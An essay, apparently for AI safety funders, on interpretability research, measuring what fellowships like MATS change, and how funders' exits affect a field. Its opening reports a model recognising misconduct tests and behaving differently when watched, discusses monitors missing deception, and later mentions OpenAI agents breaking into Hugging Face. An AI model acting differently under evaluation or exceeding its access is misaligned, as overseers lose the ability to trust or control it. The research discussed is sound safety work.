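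Nanda also described a very simple method that succeeded at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had seemed to behave perfectly in tests of misconduct, but it had recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its internal activity when it was told it was being tested with its activity when it was told it was talking to a real user. By subtracting the difference, they could make the model act as if nobody was testing it, without needing to understand the whole model.

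Both results came before Anthropic's announcement, and the Google team had tested its old approach before giving it up. But the results show only that full understanding had not yet been very useful, and a long-term programme might look useless for years before it succeeds. The Google team also urged other researchers to follow its example. If most of them do, an error in the team's reasoning will be harder to discover.

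Some researchers are still pursuing full understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field gave up on studying individual neurons because it misread its early evidence. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, which suggested that networks pack unrelated ideas together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share, and that most neurons in much larger models are understandable too.

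Other experts are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Jacob Hilton, now at the Alignment Research Center, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Hilton's figure could be a reason to continue the research or to give it up, depending on how much time remains before models become dangerous.

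Cammarata works at Goodfire, a startup whose investors may not pay for this research indefinitely. The 417 or so interpretability papers of 2025 offer little reassurance that others would continue it, because many of them may have had more modest aims. A funder could support the research quite cheaply. If each researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing, which is a guess, ten would cost $5 million a year, about 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026.

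Researchers originally hoped, among other things, that interpretability would reveal when a model was behaving well while hiding dangerous aims. Anthropic's new work addresses this problem more directly than its earlier work did, because its researchers now translate models' internal activity into text and use the results to monitor models in production. But Lindsey reported that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Monitors may also miss kinds of deception their designers never thought of, which a complete understanding of the model was supposed to catch.

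An outside team could test Anthropic's team by training hidden faults into copies of new models and asking it to find them. The outside team would need new kinds of fault each year, or the monitors' designers would learn what to look for. If Anthropic's team found eight of ten faults one year and four of ten the next, the problem would be getting worse, even if the number of interpretability papers had doubled.

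## Measuring what a fellowship changed

Funders may not know whether a fellowship helps, even in a field that keeps to its purpose, because fellows who do well afterwards might have done equally well without it. Funders therefore need to estimate the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same people or field without the programme.

### The multiplier argument

An AI safety researcher who took a few weeks away from research to persuade an equally able friend to join the field for life would almost double their own contribution over a career. Bergal (2026) calls this the multiplier effect in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, and concludes that many of the latest hires at organisations such as METR, GovAI and Anthropic's safety teams could do more good by starting programmes that bring in other people. Bergal works for the team that funds such programmes,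 and admits to having no rigorous way to compare them with direct work.

The argument depends on how valuable the researcher's own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar ability. It also assumes that the field has a job for the friend and that the friend's old career mattered less. Under these assumptions, if recruiting takes a year and the friend would then work in the field for forty, a one-in-forty chance of success is enough to break even. But if only the next five years matter, because AI systems will do the work after that, the friend would have four useful years left after recruiting, so the chance would have to be one in four.

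Several readers objected to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* in the replies. One expected that about half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Bergal replied that newcomers often do useful work within a year, but accepted that short timelines weaken the case for recruiting high school students. Bergal's argument relies on past newcomers, who didn't have to compete with today's models. The reader's objection is much weaker for policy and communications.

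Another reader asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety. Some people shouldn't, and a funder who counts every recruit as a pure gain ignores the work the recruits gave up.

Training can also produce capabilities researchers, who make AI more powerful instead of safer. One defender of MATS imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme added 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. But the 500 new capabilities researchers could still do more harm than the 500 new safety researchers do good. A commenter from MATS guessed that one typical new safety researcher makes up for 100 new capabilities researchers, or perhaps only ten, and reported that MATS alumni hold about eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. On those figures,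 MATS does far more good than harm, but the first figure is a guess by someone with a stake in the answer.

Some readers went further and blamed earlier recruiting for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders had been in contact with people worried about catastrophic risk. Bergal answered that anyone who counts the labs against the movement must also credit it with most of the present effort to make AI safe. Bergal also expected new programmes to add little to an industry that already attracts enormous resources. The second point is more useful to a funder because it bears on whether to pay for another cohort.

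### Asking people what influenced them

Bergal's main evidence that people can be persuaded comes from surveys that Coefficient Giving itself ran in 2020 and 2023. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed fairly likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Bergal reports that 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first (25%), followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing (11%).

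Bergal acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, and people may be more likely to think of a funder's grantees when the funder is asking. The answers also mostly concern events from 2020 to 2022.

Even a better sample of the same population would not give a success rate, because the survey left out people who attended a programme and then did something else. Suppose one student group has 1,000 members, 20 of whom enter the field, and another has 50 members, 10 of whom do. People in the field will mention the first group twice as often, although members of the second are ten times as likely to enter it. Only six respondents named MATS, but it had run just a few small cohorts by then, so the low number is not evidence against the programme.

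Adding up such answers also counts some careers more than once. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Bergal that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", but also credited early acquaintances, personal grants, people who encouraged the idea and the donors who provided the first money. If all of these were necessary, as they may have been, each contributor could truthfully claim to have made Apollo possible.

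Other people would have joined the field anyway, but later. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says a grant and a GovAI fellowship made the move into the field much faster, but thinks it would probably have happened anyway. The survey is decent evidence that programmes affect careers, but funders can't use it to estimate how many people the programmes add.

### What MATS alumni report

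Surveying everyone who took part in a programme solves part of the problem, provided they reply. In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in total, so about 85 did not reply, and the share for all alumni depends on what they were doing:

| If the 85 who didn't reply were... | Alumni working on alignment | Share of all 157 |
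|---|---|---|
| All doing something else | 56 | 36% |
| Half as likely to work on alignment as those who replied | 89 | 57% |
| Just as likely | 122 | 78% |
| All working on alignment | 141 | 90% |

Neither extreme is plausible, but people who have left a field are often less keen to answer questions about it, so the true share was probably below 78%. The 78% also includes the 29% of respondents who did alignment research independently, some of them on short grants. Only 49% of respondents had a job or internship in the field, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 22% to 76%.

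The survey seems to have missed some people who went into capabilities work. The published 1.4% was one respondent, and MATS later added a correction that mentioned two more who had replied too late to be included in the statistics. The ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs was 35 to one in the survey and eight to one in the commenter's more recent data. Alumni may have changed jobs since 2024, or those in capabilities may have been less likely to reply.

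MATS also asked about the counterfactual directly, and 78% of respondents said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. It would have been better to report the two answers separately, since "possibly" could mean a one-in-ten chance. Alumni also can't check what they would have done otherwise. One thought they would have become a better engineer, and another thought they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research at all.

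Later figures are similar but harder to interpret. When MATS invited applications for summer 2026, it reported that it had trained 446 fellows, that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. It didn't give a response rate, so readers can't calculate a range as they can for 2024.

In an analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey, the written summary and the table disagree about what helped alumni most. According to the summary, connections and a stronger CV mattered most and fewer alumni credited skills, but skills come first in the table. The table is the better guide here, but its employment columns also look wrong. It lists 94% of the 18 respondents from the most recent cohort as working at AI safety organisations and 100% as working at frontier labs. Hardly anyone works for both, so this is probably a coding error, and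 a funder should ignore those columns until someone has checked them against the original answers.

### Fellows and rejected applicants

Even a perfect alumni survey would show only what fellows did next. Rejected applicants give some idea of what fellows would have done without the fellowship, because they wanted the same career and many of them pursue it anyway. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* reports that 72% of early-career medical researchers who won a training award at Harvard later got NIH funding, compared with 58% of rejected applicants. The award probably raised the funding rate by at most 14 percentage points, since the selectors were trying to pick the better candidates. The comparison also left out anyone who had quit this kind of research, so it could not measure whether the award kept people in research, which is one of its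 purposes.

A fairer comparison is between applicants who were almost equally good to begin with. If a programme accepts everyone who scores 80 or more, people who scored 79 and 80 should be much alike, and a large difference in their later careers is probably due to the programme. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, applied this idea to applications for NIH fellowships between 1980 and 2000. They found that a fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, a 20% increase.

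The method works only if the score really decides who gets in. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, interviewed NIH staff and found that they also considered how well a proposal fitted their institute's priorities. About one decision in eight went against the order of the scores. Heggeness and colleagues therefore rejected the cut-off method for these fellowships and matched each fellow with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. Their sample covered 14,276 applicants from 1996 to 2008:

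| Later success | Fellows | Rejected applicants | Simple difference | Difference after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won an NIH research grant | 26.6% | 16.5% | 10.1 points | 4.0 to 6.3 points |
| Won a major independent grant | 20.4% | 12.2% | 8.2 points | 2.6 to 4.6 points |

Roughly half of the fellows' advantage therefore came from who they were rather than from the fellowship. An award cost about $49,000 in 2008, so the NIH paid roughly $1.1 million to $1.9 million for each additional winner of a major grant. That money also paid for the research the fellows did during their awards.

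Heggeness and colleagues may have been too strict about cut-offs, which can still help measure an award's effect when the chance of winning jumps sharply at a certain score. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found such a jump for larger NIH grants. They compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won with 623 who narrowly missed, and estimated that a near miss added 12.6 percentage points to the chance of permanently leaving the NIH system within ten years. But the near-miss scientists who stayed wrote more highly cited papers than the winners, so an evaluator who followed only scientists still in the system might conclude that grants are bad for scientists.

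Wang and colleagues thought that failure had improved those who persevered. A later study of more than 100,000 applications to six funders makes this less likely. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* attributes the pattern mainly to selection, because rejected researchers are more likely to apply again if their work has gone well in the meantime. Science|Business reported that 26% of early winners in the same study won funding later in their careers, compared with 15% of early losers. This was largely because the winners applied more often. Much of a fellowship's benefit may therefore come from keeping people from giving up, and an evaluator who records only successes will miss how that happens.

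AI safety programmes already have groups of applicants they could compare. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 MATS applicants. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put about 63 on a waiting list. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second were in the field three years later, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 14 points either way. Researchers could therefore detect a large effect from one cohort, but not a modest one. Combining four cohorts of that size would halve the margin, as long as MATS could trace nearly everybody.

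### Matching people from different programmes

When a programme lacks usable scores or a list of rejected applicants, an evaluator can compare its fellows with similar people elsewhere. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) did this for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which appoints established biologists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. An NIH grant, by contrast, usually pays for a specific project over three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails may not get another.

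Hughes investigators were already outstanding when they were appointed, so Azoulay and colleagues compared them with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the scientists who most resembled the Hughes investigators, and compared each scientist's work before and after the appointment. The programme raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. Hughes investigators also produced 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than their least cited earlier work.

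The flops make the result more believable. If the institute had merely picked scientists who were about to do brilliant work, we would expect more hits and fewer flops. People who run a fellowship meant to encourage bold research should likewise expect some of the fellows' projects to fail, and worry if none do.

Evaluators can match people only on what they can observe. The institute's selectors may have noticed promise that didn't show up in prizes or publications. Its investigators also had more money and prestige, and perhaps better students, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. For AI safety, motivation would be the hardest trait to match. A machine learning engineer who never applied to a safety fellowship may look identical on paper to one who did, but is much less likely to enter the field. Better comparison groups are people who attend the same programme later,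 as in the study of federal judges, and people who turned down an offer for family or visa reasons.

### Drawing lots

Lotteries remove the need to guess about motivation, because chance decides who gets in. A funder can still reject the weak applications and accept the outstanding ones, drawing lots only among those it can't confidently rank.

The British Academy has allocated its small research grants partly by lottery since 2022. Experts first check whether each application is good enough, and the academy draws the winners at random from the roughly 60% that pass, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). It extended the trial to 2028 because the grants last up to two years, and three years was too short to see their results. Fellowships can use the method too. In Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Tūāpapa Future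 Leader Fellowship* in New Zealand, 154 of 194 eligible applicants entered a ballot for 20 places in 2025.

A lottery is fair, but measuring a fellowship's effect with one takes many applicants. Researchers at HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, helped run the first randomised study of whether medical research funding makes scientists more productive. It followed 88 applicants to another New Zealand scheme for an average of 3.8 years. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results inconclusive. They were compatible with funded scientists publishing a third less than the others or 39% more.

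Mentors spend months with their fellows, so they may reasonably dislike leaving the choice to chance. They could draw lots only among applicants they would be happy to take. If MATS had given 90 of its 126 offers in the usual way and drawn lots for the other 36 among the remaining 99 ranked applicants, every fellow would still have been someone a mentor wanted. Four such cohorts would measure the effect to within about nine points. The estimate would apply only to borderline applicants, but those are the people a larger programme would admit, so their results matter most to a funder considering paying for more places.

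When jobs are scarce, a lottery-based evaluation can overstate how much a fellowship enlarges the field. Suppose 20 people compete for ten jobs and a lottery gives ten of them a fellowship. Eight fellows and two of the others get jobs. The fellowship appears to raise the chance of entering the field by 60 percentage points, but the field would have gained ten workers without it. The fellows may be better at the work, which would be a separate benefit. An evaluator could ask employers whether they would otherwise have hired someone else or left the post empty. Comparisons based on cut-offs or matching have the same weakness, which is serious in a field with far more fellowship graduates than openings.

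### The cost of an additional career

A funder can combine the results in one formula:

*Cost per additional career = total cost ÷ (fellows × (share in the field − share who would have entered anyway))*

In summer 2026 each MATS fellow got a $15,000 stipend and up to $12,000 of computing, as well as housing, meals, travel and a research manager. Suppose a similar programme costs $60,000 per fellow in all, which is a guess, and trains 100 people for $6 million. Suppose also that 80 of them work in the field three years later.

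| Share who would have entered anyway | Additional careers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | $75,000 |
| 40% | 40 | $150,000 |
| 60% | 20 | $300,000 |
| 70% | 10 | $600,000 |
| 75% | 5 | $1.2 million |
| 80% | 0 | No additional careers at any price |

The programme looks equally successful in every row because 80% of its fellows are in the field. If 60% would have entered anyway, cutting costs by a tenth would save $30,000 per additional career. If that share is 70% instead, the cost per additional career doubles. A funder should therefore spend more effort on estimating the share who would have entered anyway than on trimming stipends.

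Nobody knows this share for AI safety. In the Harvard programme, the rejected applicants' success rate was about four-fifths of the awardees'. If the same ratio held for AI safety, 64 of the 80 would have entered anyway and each additional career would cost $375,000. The real share could be lower because AI safety has fewer established routes than medicine, or higher because strong applicants rejected by one fellowship can now try many others.

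The formula also leaves out the benefit of people entering the field sooner. Suppose 20 careers are additional and the other 60 people started a year earlier than they otherwise would have. Over ten years, the additional careers provide 200 years of work and the earlier starts provide 60. If only the next three years matter, both provide 60 years, so the formula would miss half the benefit.

Some careers are also more valuable than others. One fellow who starts a good organisation may matter more than ten who fill posts that others could have filled, so a programme that produces few additional careers might still be worth its cost. But this argument is easy to abuse, because almost any large programme has at least one impressive graduate. A funder who relies on it should say in advance what would count as exceptional, then look for equally impressive people among the rejected applicants.

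### What to record from the first cohort

Evaluators can't recover much of this information later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 569 of about 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 had applied before, so plenty of rejected people keep trying. But the application form asked only whether they had applied, not when or how far they had got. A new programme can avoid such gaps by recording the following for every applicant:

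- Scores, rankings and the final decision, with a reason whenever a decision goes against the scores.
- What the applicant will do if rejected, including other offers, and how likely they think they are to be working in the field in two years. Ask before they hear the result, because an offer or a rejection will colour the answer.
- Permission to contact them for five years, and a link to a public profile. Profiles can fill in for people who don't reply, as they did for the dataset of 647 former fellows.
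- Their main work after one, two and five years, in the same categories for fellows and rejected applicants. The categories should separate permanent jobs from short grants, and safety work from capabilities work.
- Later applications to this programme and others, successful or not.
- The full cost, including the hours mentors spend on selection and supervision.

Rejected applicants have little reason to answer a survey, so a programme should offer them something, such as a small payment or useful feedback. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* recommends that every organisation at least send them a letter suggesting other opportunities and ways to improve, and it includes templates. Such letters would slightly shrink the measured effect of a fellowship, because they would also help the comparison group.

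MATS could also test the letters' effect with an experiment. It turned down about 2,000 people in summer 2026. If it sent a detailed letter to a random half and its usual letter to the rest, it could measure the effect on the share who later entered the field to within about four percentage points. This would cost little more than tracing the applicants.

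## Planning for the end of a funder's support

*Exit* is a funder's planned or sudden end of support for a field. A fellow who is still in the field after five years may be living on a grant from the same funder that paid for the fellowship. A survey would count this as a lasting career, but nobody can tell before exit whether it will continue without that funder. Posts that universities, governments or paying clients support usually survive exit, as most of the faculty posts Whitaker paid for presumably did. A post that depends on grants survives only if another donor takes over.

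Funders planning an exit have little research to guide them. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2017) calls the literature on exits "painfully thin", and the Johnson Center for Philanthropy (2019) also found that little is known about the long-term effects of exits on grantees and fields. Kibbe (2018), a director at a California foundation, thinks the effects depend partly on how far the funder's support outpaced everyone else's, and on whether it ended sooner than grantees expected.

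### Three planned exits

The Hewlett Foundation began funding conflict resolution, the use of negotiation and mediation to settle disputes, in 1984. Its grants helped build 18 university centres and several professional associations, according to the foundation's *Supporting the Study and Practice of Conflict Resolution*. In 2014 the foundation started a similar programme for cyber policy, which includes subjects such as computer security, encryption and privacy. The MacArthur Foundation had funded work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s, and its grants made up roughly half of the field's private funding.

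| | Hewlett, conflict resolution | MacArthur, nuclear security | Hewlett, cyber policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $160 million, 1984–2004 | $460 million over three decades, then $100 million in 2015–2020 | $163.6 million, 2014–2023 |
| Notice | About 14 months | Nearly three years | About six years |
| Closing grants | $11.2 million in the last year | Over $30 million in three years | $20–24 million to four colleges and universities |
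| Afterwards | Some university teaching continued and mediators still had clients | Grantees struggled to replace the money | University programmes looked secure, think tanks less so |

The foundations ended the three programmes for different reasons. According to Hewlett's 2004 annual report, the foundation decided in October 2003 that conflict resolution had become fairly self-sufficient and that its money could do more elsewhere. For cyber policy, Hewlett set the end date long before it could know how the field would turn out. Digital Watch's *William and Flora Hewlett Foundation* records that it renewed the programme in 2017 to run through 2023. MacArthur left because it saw no "line of sight" to its goals within the time it had allowed, according to its *Hard choices and inspiring creativity*. One of those goals was to stop countries making new material for bombs.

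### What lasted

Universities were the best place to fund work that would outlast Hewlett's support. George Mason University's conflict resolution institute was one of the 18 centres Hewlett supported. In 2013, nine years after Hewlett's exit, Kevin Avruch, a professor there, was still writing about how to teach the subject in *Does Our Field Have a Centre?*. The other 17 centres may have fared differently, but students' fees give a university a reason to keep a popular course.

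Hewlett gave $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and Berkeley at the start of its cyber programme. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which Hewlett commissioned, reports that many interviewees expected the university programmes to endure. It was unclear whether the think tanks had enough money to endure too. Hewlett's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* was more optimistic, predicting that the groundwork it had helped lay would "persist and thrive". The evaluation is the better guide to the think tanks, but it came out before Hewlett left, so it records only what people expected to happen.

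Conflict resolution also had the advantage that mediators can charge the people whose disputes they settle. The American Arbitration Association, whose members and staff work in the business, now has a charitable foundation, the AAA-ICDR Foundation, that supports a university programme at Ohio State. The foundation marked its tenth anniversary in 2026, so it began about twelve years after Hewlett left. A funder can't count on a profession to pay for its own university teaching straight away.

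Nuclear policy has few paying clients. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy, in *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, that MacArthur's staff had treated them well and helped them find other donors, but the nuclear field still had the most acute difficulties of the four that MacArthur was leaving. This support and three years' notice didn't produce enough new funders. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put the funding gap at about $5 million a year from 2024, even after allowing for new funders such as Longview. By then MacArthur was giving about $10 million a year, down from about $17 million in 2015–2020.

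Young specialists are much harder to trace than organisations. Informing Change found that enrolment in the cyber programmes Hewlett supported rose, but that demand for graduates in cyber policy was still low. A university can keep teaching a subject for years after the funder leaves while its graduates take jobs in other fields. A funder should track the graduates as well as the departments before it declares an exit successful.

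### How to spend the last grants

In its final year of conflict resolution grants, Hewlett gave $11.2 million, about 40% more than in an average year. Most of the money paid for research, professional associations and organisations' general costs. Only about 3% went towards helping ten organisations with things like business plans and fundraising. Hewlett also began teaching other foundations about the field that year, which was late because a foundation that first hears about a field from a departing funder has reason to wonder why the funder is leaving.

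The cyber programme had more time to attract other donors, but it may have put some off. Several people told Informing Change that other foundations might have joined if Hewlett had approached them as partners early on. Hewlett's large early grants may have made other foundations' money seem unnecessary. Hewlett could reply that few foundations like to fund work whose results are uncertain and hard to measure, so somebody had to go first. As a compromise, a funder could start alone and make later grants depend on finding a second donor.

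The MacArthur Foundation made 42 closing grants, according to its *Nuclear Challenges capstone’s final grantees*. Its *Nuclear Challenges capstone evaluation and learning synthesis* lists bringing new people and organisations into the field as one of the grants' four aims. Nine of the last 14 grantees received money to support new voices and underrepresented communities. This is an odd choice when the field's largest funder is about to leave, because the newcomers will compete for fewer jobs. New people might attract new donors, and the field may have needed them anyway. But unless somebody has agreed to pay them afterwards, it is safer to spend closing grants on the salaries of people already in the field.

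### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund's grantees got no advance notice. The fund started in February 2022, and by the end of June it had committed about $132 million in grants and investments, some of it for AI safety. It gave $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center. On 10 November, as customers struggled to get their money out of FTX, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

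Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money. American law lets the administrators of a bankrupt company recover some of the money it gave away before it failed, to repay its creditors. A supplier who acted in good faith can often keep a payment because it provided something in return, but a charity that received a gift usually has a weaker defence, even if it has spent the money on salaries. The Alignment Research Center said it would return its grant. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to repay about $27 million, the amount it had received from FTX and the fund in 2022. FTX's administrators also sought records from the Center for AI Safety about the $6.5 million it had received.

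Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost their funding, and it filled part of the gap. But that month it also paused most new commitments on AI and other catastrophic risks while it worked out what it could afford. Much of its main donors' wealth was in Meta shares, which lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. As a result, two funders that seemed independent had less to give at the same time.

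AI safety kept growing after the collapse. This is good evidence that the field can survive losing a big donor when a bigger one remains. It doesn't show that the field could survive losing Coefficient Giving, because there is now no larger funder to rely on.

### Which AI safety posts would survive

Coefficient Giving expects to provide about $1 billion in 2026, and the other funders on Manifund's list expect to provide a combined $850 million or so. If Coefficient Giving stopped giving and the others kept to their plans, their total would still exceed what the whole list, including Coefficient Giving, gave in 2025. In theory, the field could return to its 2025 budget without closing anything that existed then.

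In practice the money wouldn't reach the same organisations. About $250 million of the $850 million comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which is an awkward source for anyone who evaluates OpenAI. New funders would also need months to assess hundreds of organisations they had never supported.

| Post | Who mainly pays | If Coefficient Giving stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at a frontier lab | The company | Survives, but can't replace outside scrutiny |
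| Tester at Britain's AI Security Institute | The government | Survives as long as ministers want it |
| Professor of computer science | The university | Survives, though students and computing may not |
| Evaluator at a non-profit | Donors | Lasts until the money in hand runs out |
| Fellowship organiser | Donors, often one large one | Ends within months unless another donor steps in |
| Independent researcher | A short grant | Ends with the grant |

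If a funder left, the jobs that survived would mostly be with employers that have their own interests in AI, so the field would become less independent as well as smaller. Redwood Research is one organization that could be lost. OpenAI brought it in to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. A lab's own staff could do similar technical work, but readers would have less reason to trust the result.

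### Donors whose wealth is in AI shares

Many of the expected new donors own shares in AI companies, so they could lose money at the same time, as the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy did. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Stan warns that outside scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

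Anthropic listed in November at $83 a share, and within days the price fell below that (Reuters, *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*, 2026). On 24 November it fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). At that low, the founders' $112 billion pledge was worth about $102 billion.

The largest donors could easily withstand a fall of that size, or even a much bigger one. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million for AI safety is about 0.2% of its stake in OpenAI, so it could give the same amount even if the stake lost half its value. But it might choose not to, because foundations tend to set their budgets as a share of their assets. Open Philanthropy was still very rich when it paused new commitments in 2022.

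Employees are probably less dependable donors than foundations, because they may want to buy a house before they give. Pollard reports that Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with more shares. A fall in the share price therefore reduces the value of both the gift and the match. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), the value of Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund will also depend on the company's value.

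If a donor's shares fell in value, new grants would suffer most, as they did at NIH when its budget stopped growing. Suppose a donor plans to give $500 million a year, of which $200 million is already owed on earlier grants. If the donor's shares lose half their value and the budget is cut to $250 million, only $50 million is left for new grants instead of $300 million, a drop of 83%. Organisations that have just hired people in the hope of a grant would suffer first.

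Donors can protect grantees by selling some AI shares early and holding the money in safer assets. The drawback is that AI shares should do best when AI is advancing fastest, which may be when safety work most needs money, so a donor who sells too soon will have less to give then. But this reason to hold shares fails if they crash while the models already in use remain dangerous, and larger grants later don't help an organisation that has to pay salaries next month. It makes sense to keep two or three years of planned grants in safe assets and take risks with the rest. A crash would also leave skilled engineers looking for work, and a donor with cash could hire them for less.

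### The choices and what they cost

Long notice is the simplest protection. If a funder gives an organisation $2 million a year and reduces this to 75%, 50% and then 25% over three years, the exit costs $3 million. This gives the organisation time to find out whether anyone else will pay, and to change course if nobody will. But good staff may leave as soon as they hear the news, and the funder spends three years paying for work it no longer considers the best use of its money. Much shorter notice can still help. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* reports that when Open Society Foundations restructured in 2021, it expected to spend $400 million on closing grants and offered up to 18 months of support. Some groups still complained that they were losing money when they needed it most.

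With an endowment, an organisation doesn't need notice that a funder is leaving. But an endowment that spends 4% a year has to be 25 times the organisation's annual budget, so few organisations should get one. It also keeps paying for work that has become pointless, which is a serious risk in a subject that changes as fast as AI.

Matching grants from universities cost the funder less and show whether the university wants the post. They also give the university a say in whom it hires and what that person teaches, and they take years to arrange. Kibbe quotes one grantmaker who thought "the most durable investments" were those closest to the grantee's own purposes. A computer science department is therefore more likely to keep a professor of machine learning who works on safety than a separate centre for AI risk.

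Government can support more people than any donor, and it is the natural employer for inspectors. But moving a programme into government takes a long time, and a new administration can reverse the move. Government pay is also lower, so some staff won't transfer. A funder should stay until the first salaries appear in a government budget, even if officials have already promised to take over the programme.

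Charging clients can work for training and advice, but it is a poor way to fund evaluators if their only clients are the companies they evaluate. Even organisations with a long record of useful work for others can close. The Meridian Institute, a conflict resolution organisation, announced that it would close after 28 years, and its leaders stressed how much unrestricted funding can help an organisation in trouble.

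Some programmes should simply end. WaterSHED set out to build a market for toilets and clean water products in Cambodia within ten years and then leave, and it closed in 2021, according to Devex's *a good way for an NGO to go out of business*. A fellowship meant to relieve a shortage of researchers could likewise close once employers can fill their posts without it, or once AI systems do the work. Its staff can always find a reason to continue, so they and the funder should agree at the start on what would count as finished.

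Setting an end date isn't enough. The MacArthur Foundation pointed out that nearly 13,500 nuclear weapons remained when its programme reached its deadline, and Russia invaded Ukraine a year after the foundation announced its exit. The foundation had good reason to doubt that its strategy would succeed, but the danger had not gone away.

### A test in months

A funder can find out how well an organisation would cope by asking how long it could operate without its largest donor:

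*Months = usable reserves ÷ (monthly costs − monthly income from everyone else)*

If income from other sources covers its costs, an organisation can continue indefinitely after a funder leaves. Otherwise, how long it can continue depends on its usable reserves, meaning money in the bank that it is free to spend on salaries. These exclude money reserved for a particular project and promised grants, since a funder can collapse before paying them, as the Future Fund did. The organisation should also subtract the cost of closing properly, including rent and redundancy pay, from its reserves.

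Here are three imaginary organisations. In the last row, a fall in AI shares also makes all their other donors halve their giving. The university centre gets its other income from the university, so this doesn't affect it.

| | Fellowship | Evaluation non-profit | University centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly costs | $1 million | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| Monthly income from everyone else | $200,000 | $900,000 | $240,000 |
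| Usable reserves | $4 million | $9 million | $600,000 |
| Months without the largest donor | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Months if other donors also halve their giving | 4 | 9 | 10 |

The evaluation non-profit looks safest at first, but if the other donors cut back, the university centre looks safest, despite having by far the smallest reserves. A funder should therefore run the test twice, the second time leaving out or reducing any income that depends on the same shares.

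How many months of funding an organisation needs in hand depends on what it has promised people. Finding a new large donor might easily take a year, so twelve months is a sensible minimum for an organisation with permanent staff. A supervisor whose student has two years left needs 24 months of funding for that student's post. A fellowship can manage with less, provided it has enough to finish the current cohort and stops accepting people when the money is in doubt.

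Larger reserves are expensive at first. If Coefficient Giving paid all its AI safety grants six months further ahead, it would need an extra $500 million, about half of what it expects to give in 2026. The money wouldn't be lost, but it couldn't go to new projects that year. Coefficient Giving could start with organisations that have less than twelve months of reserves and do work nobody else would take over. It should ask organisations for their reserve figures in confidence, because staff who see a low number may start looking for other jobs.
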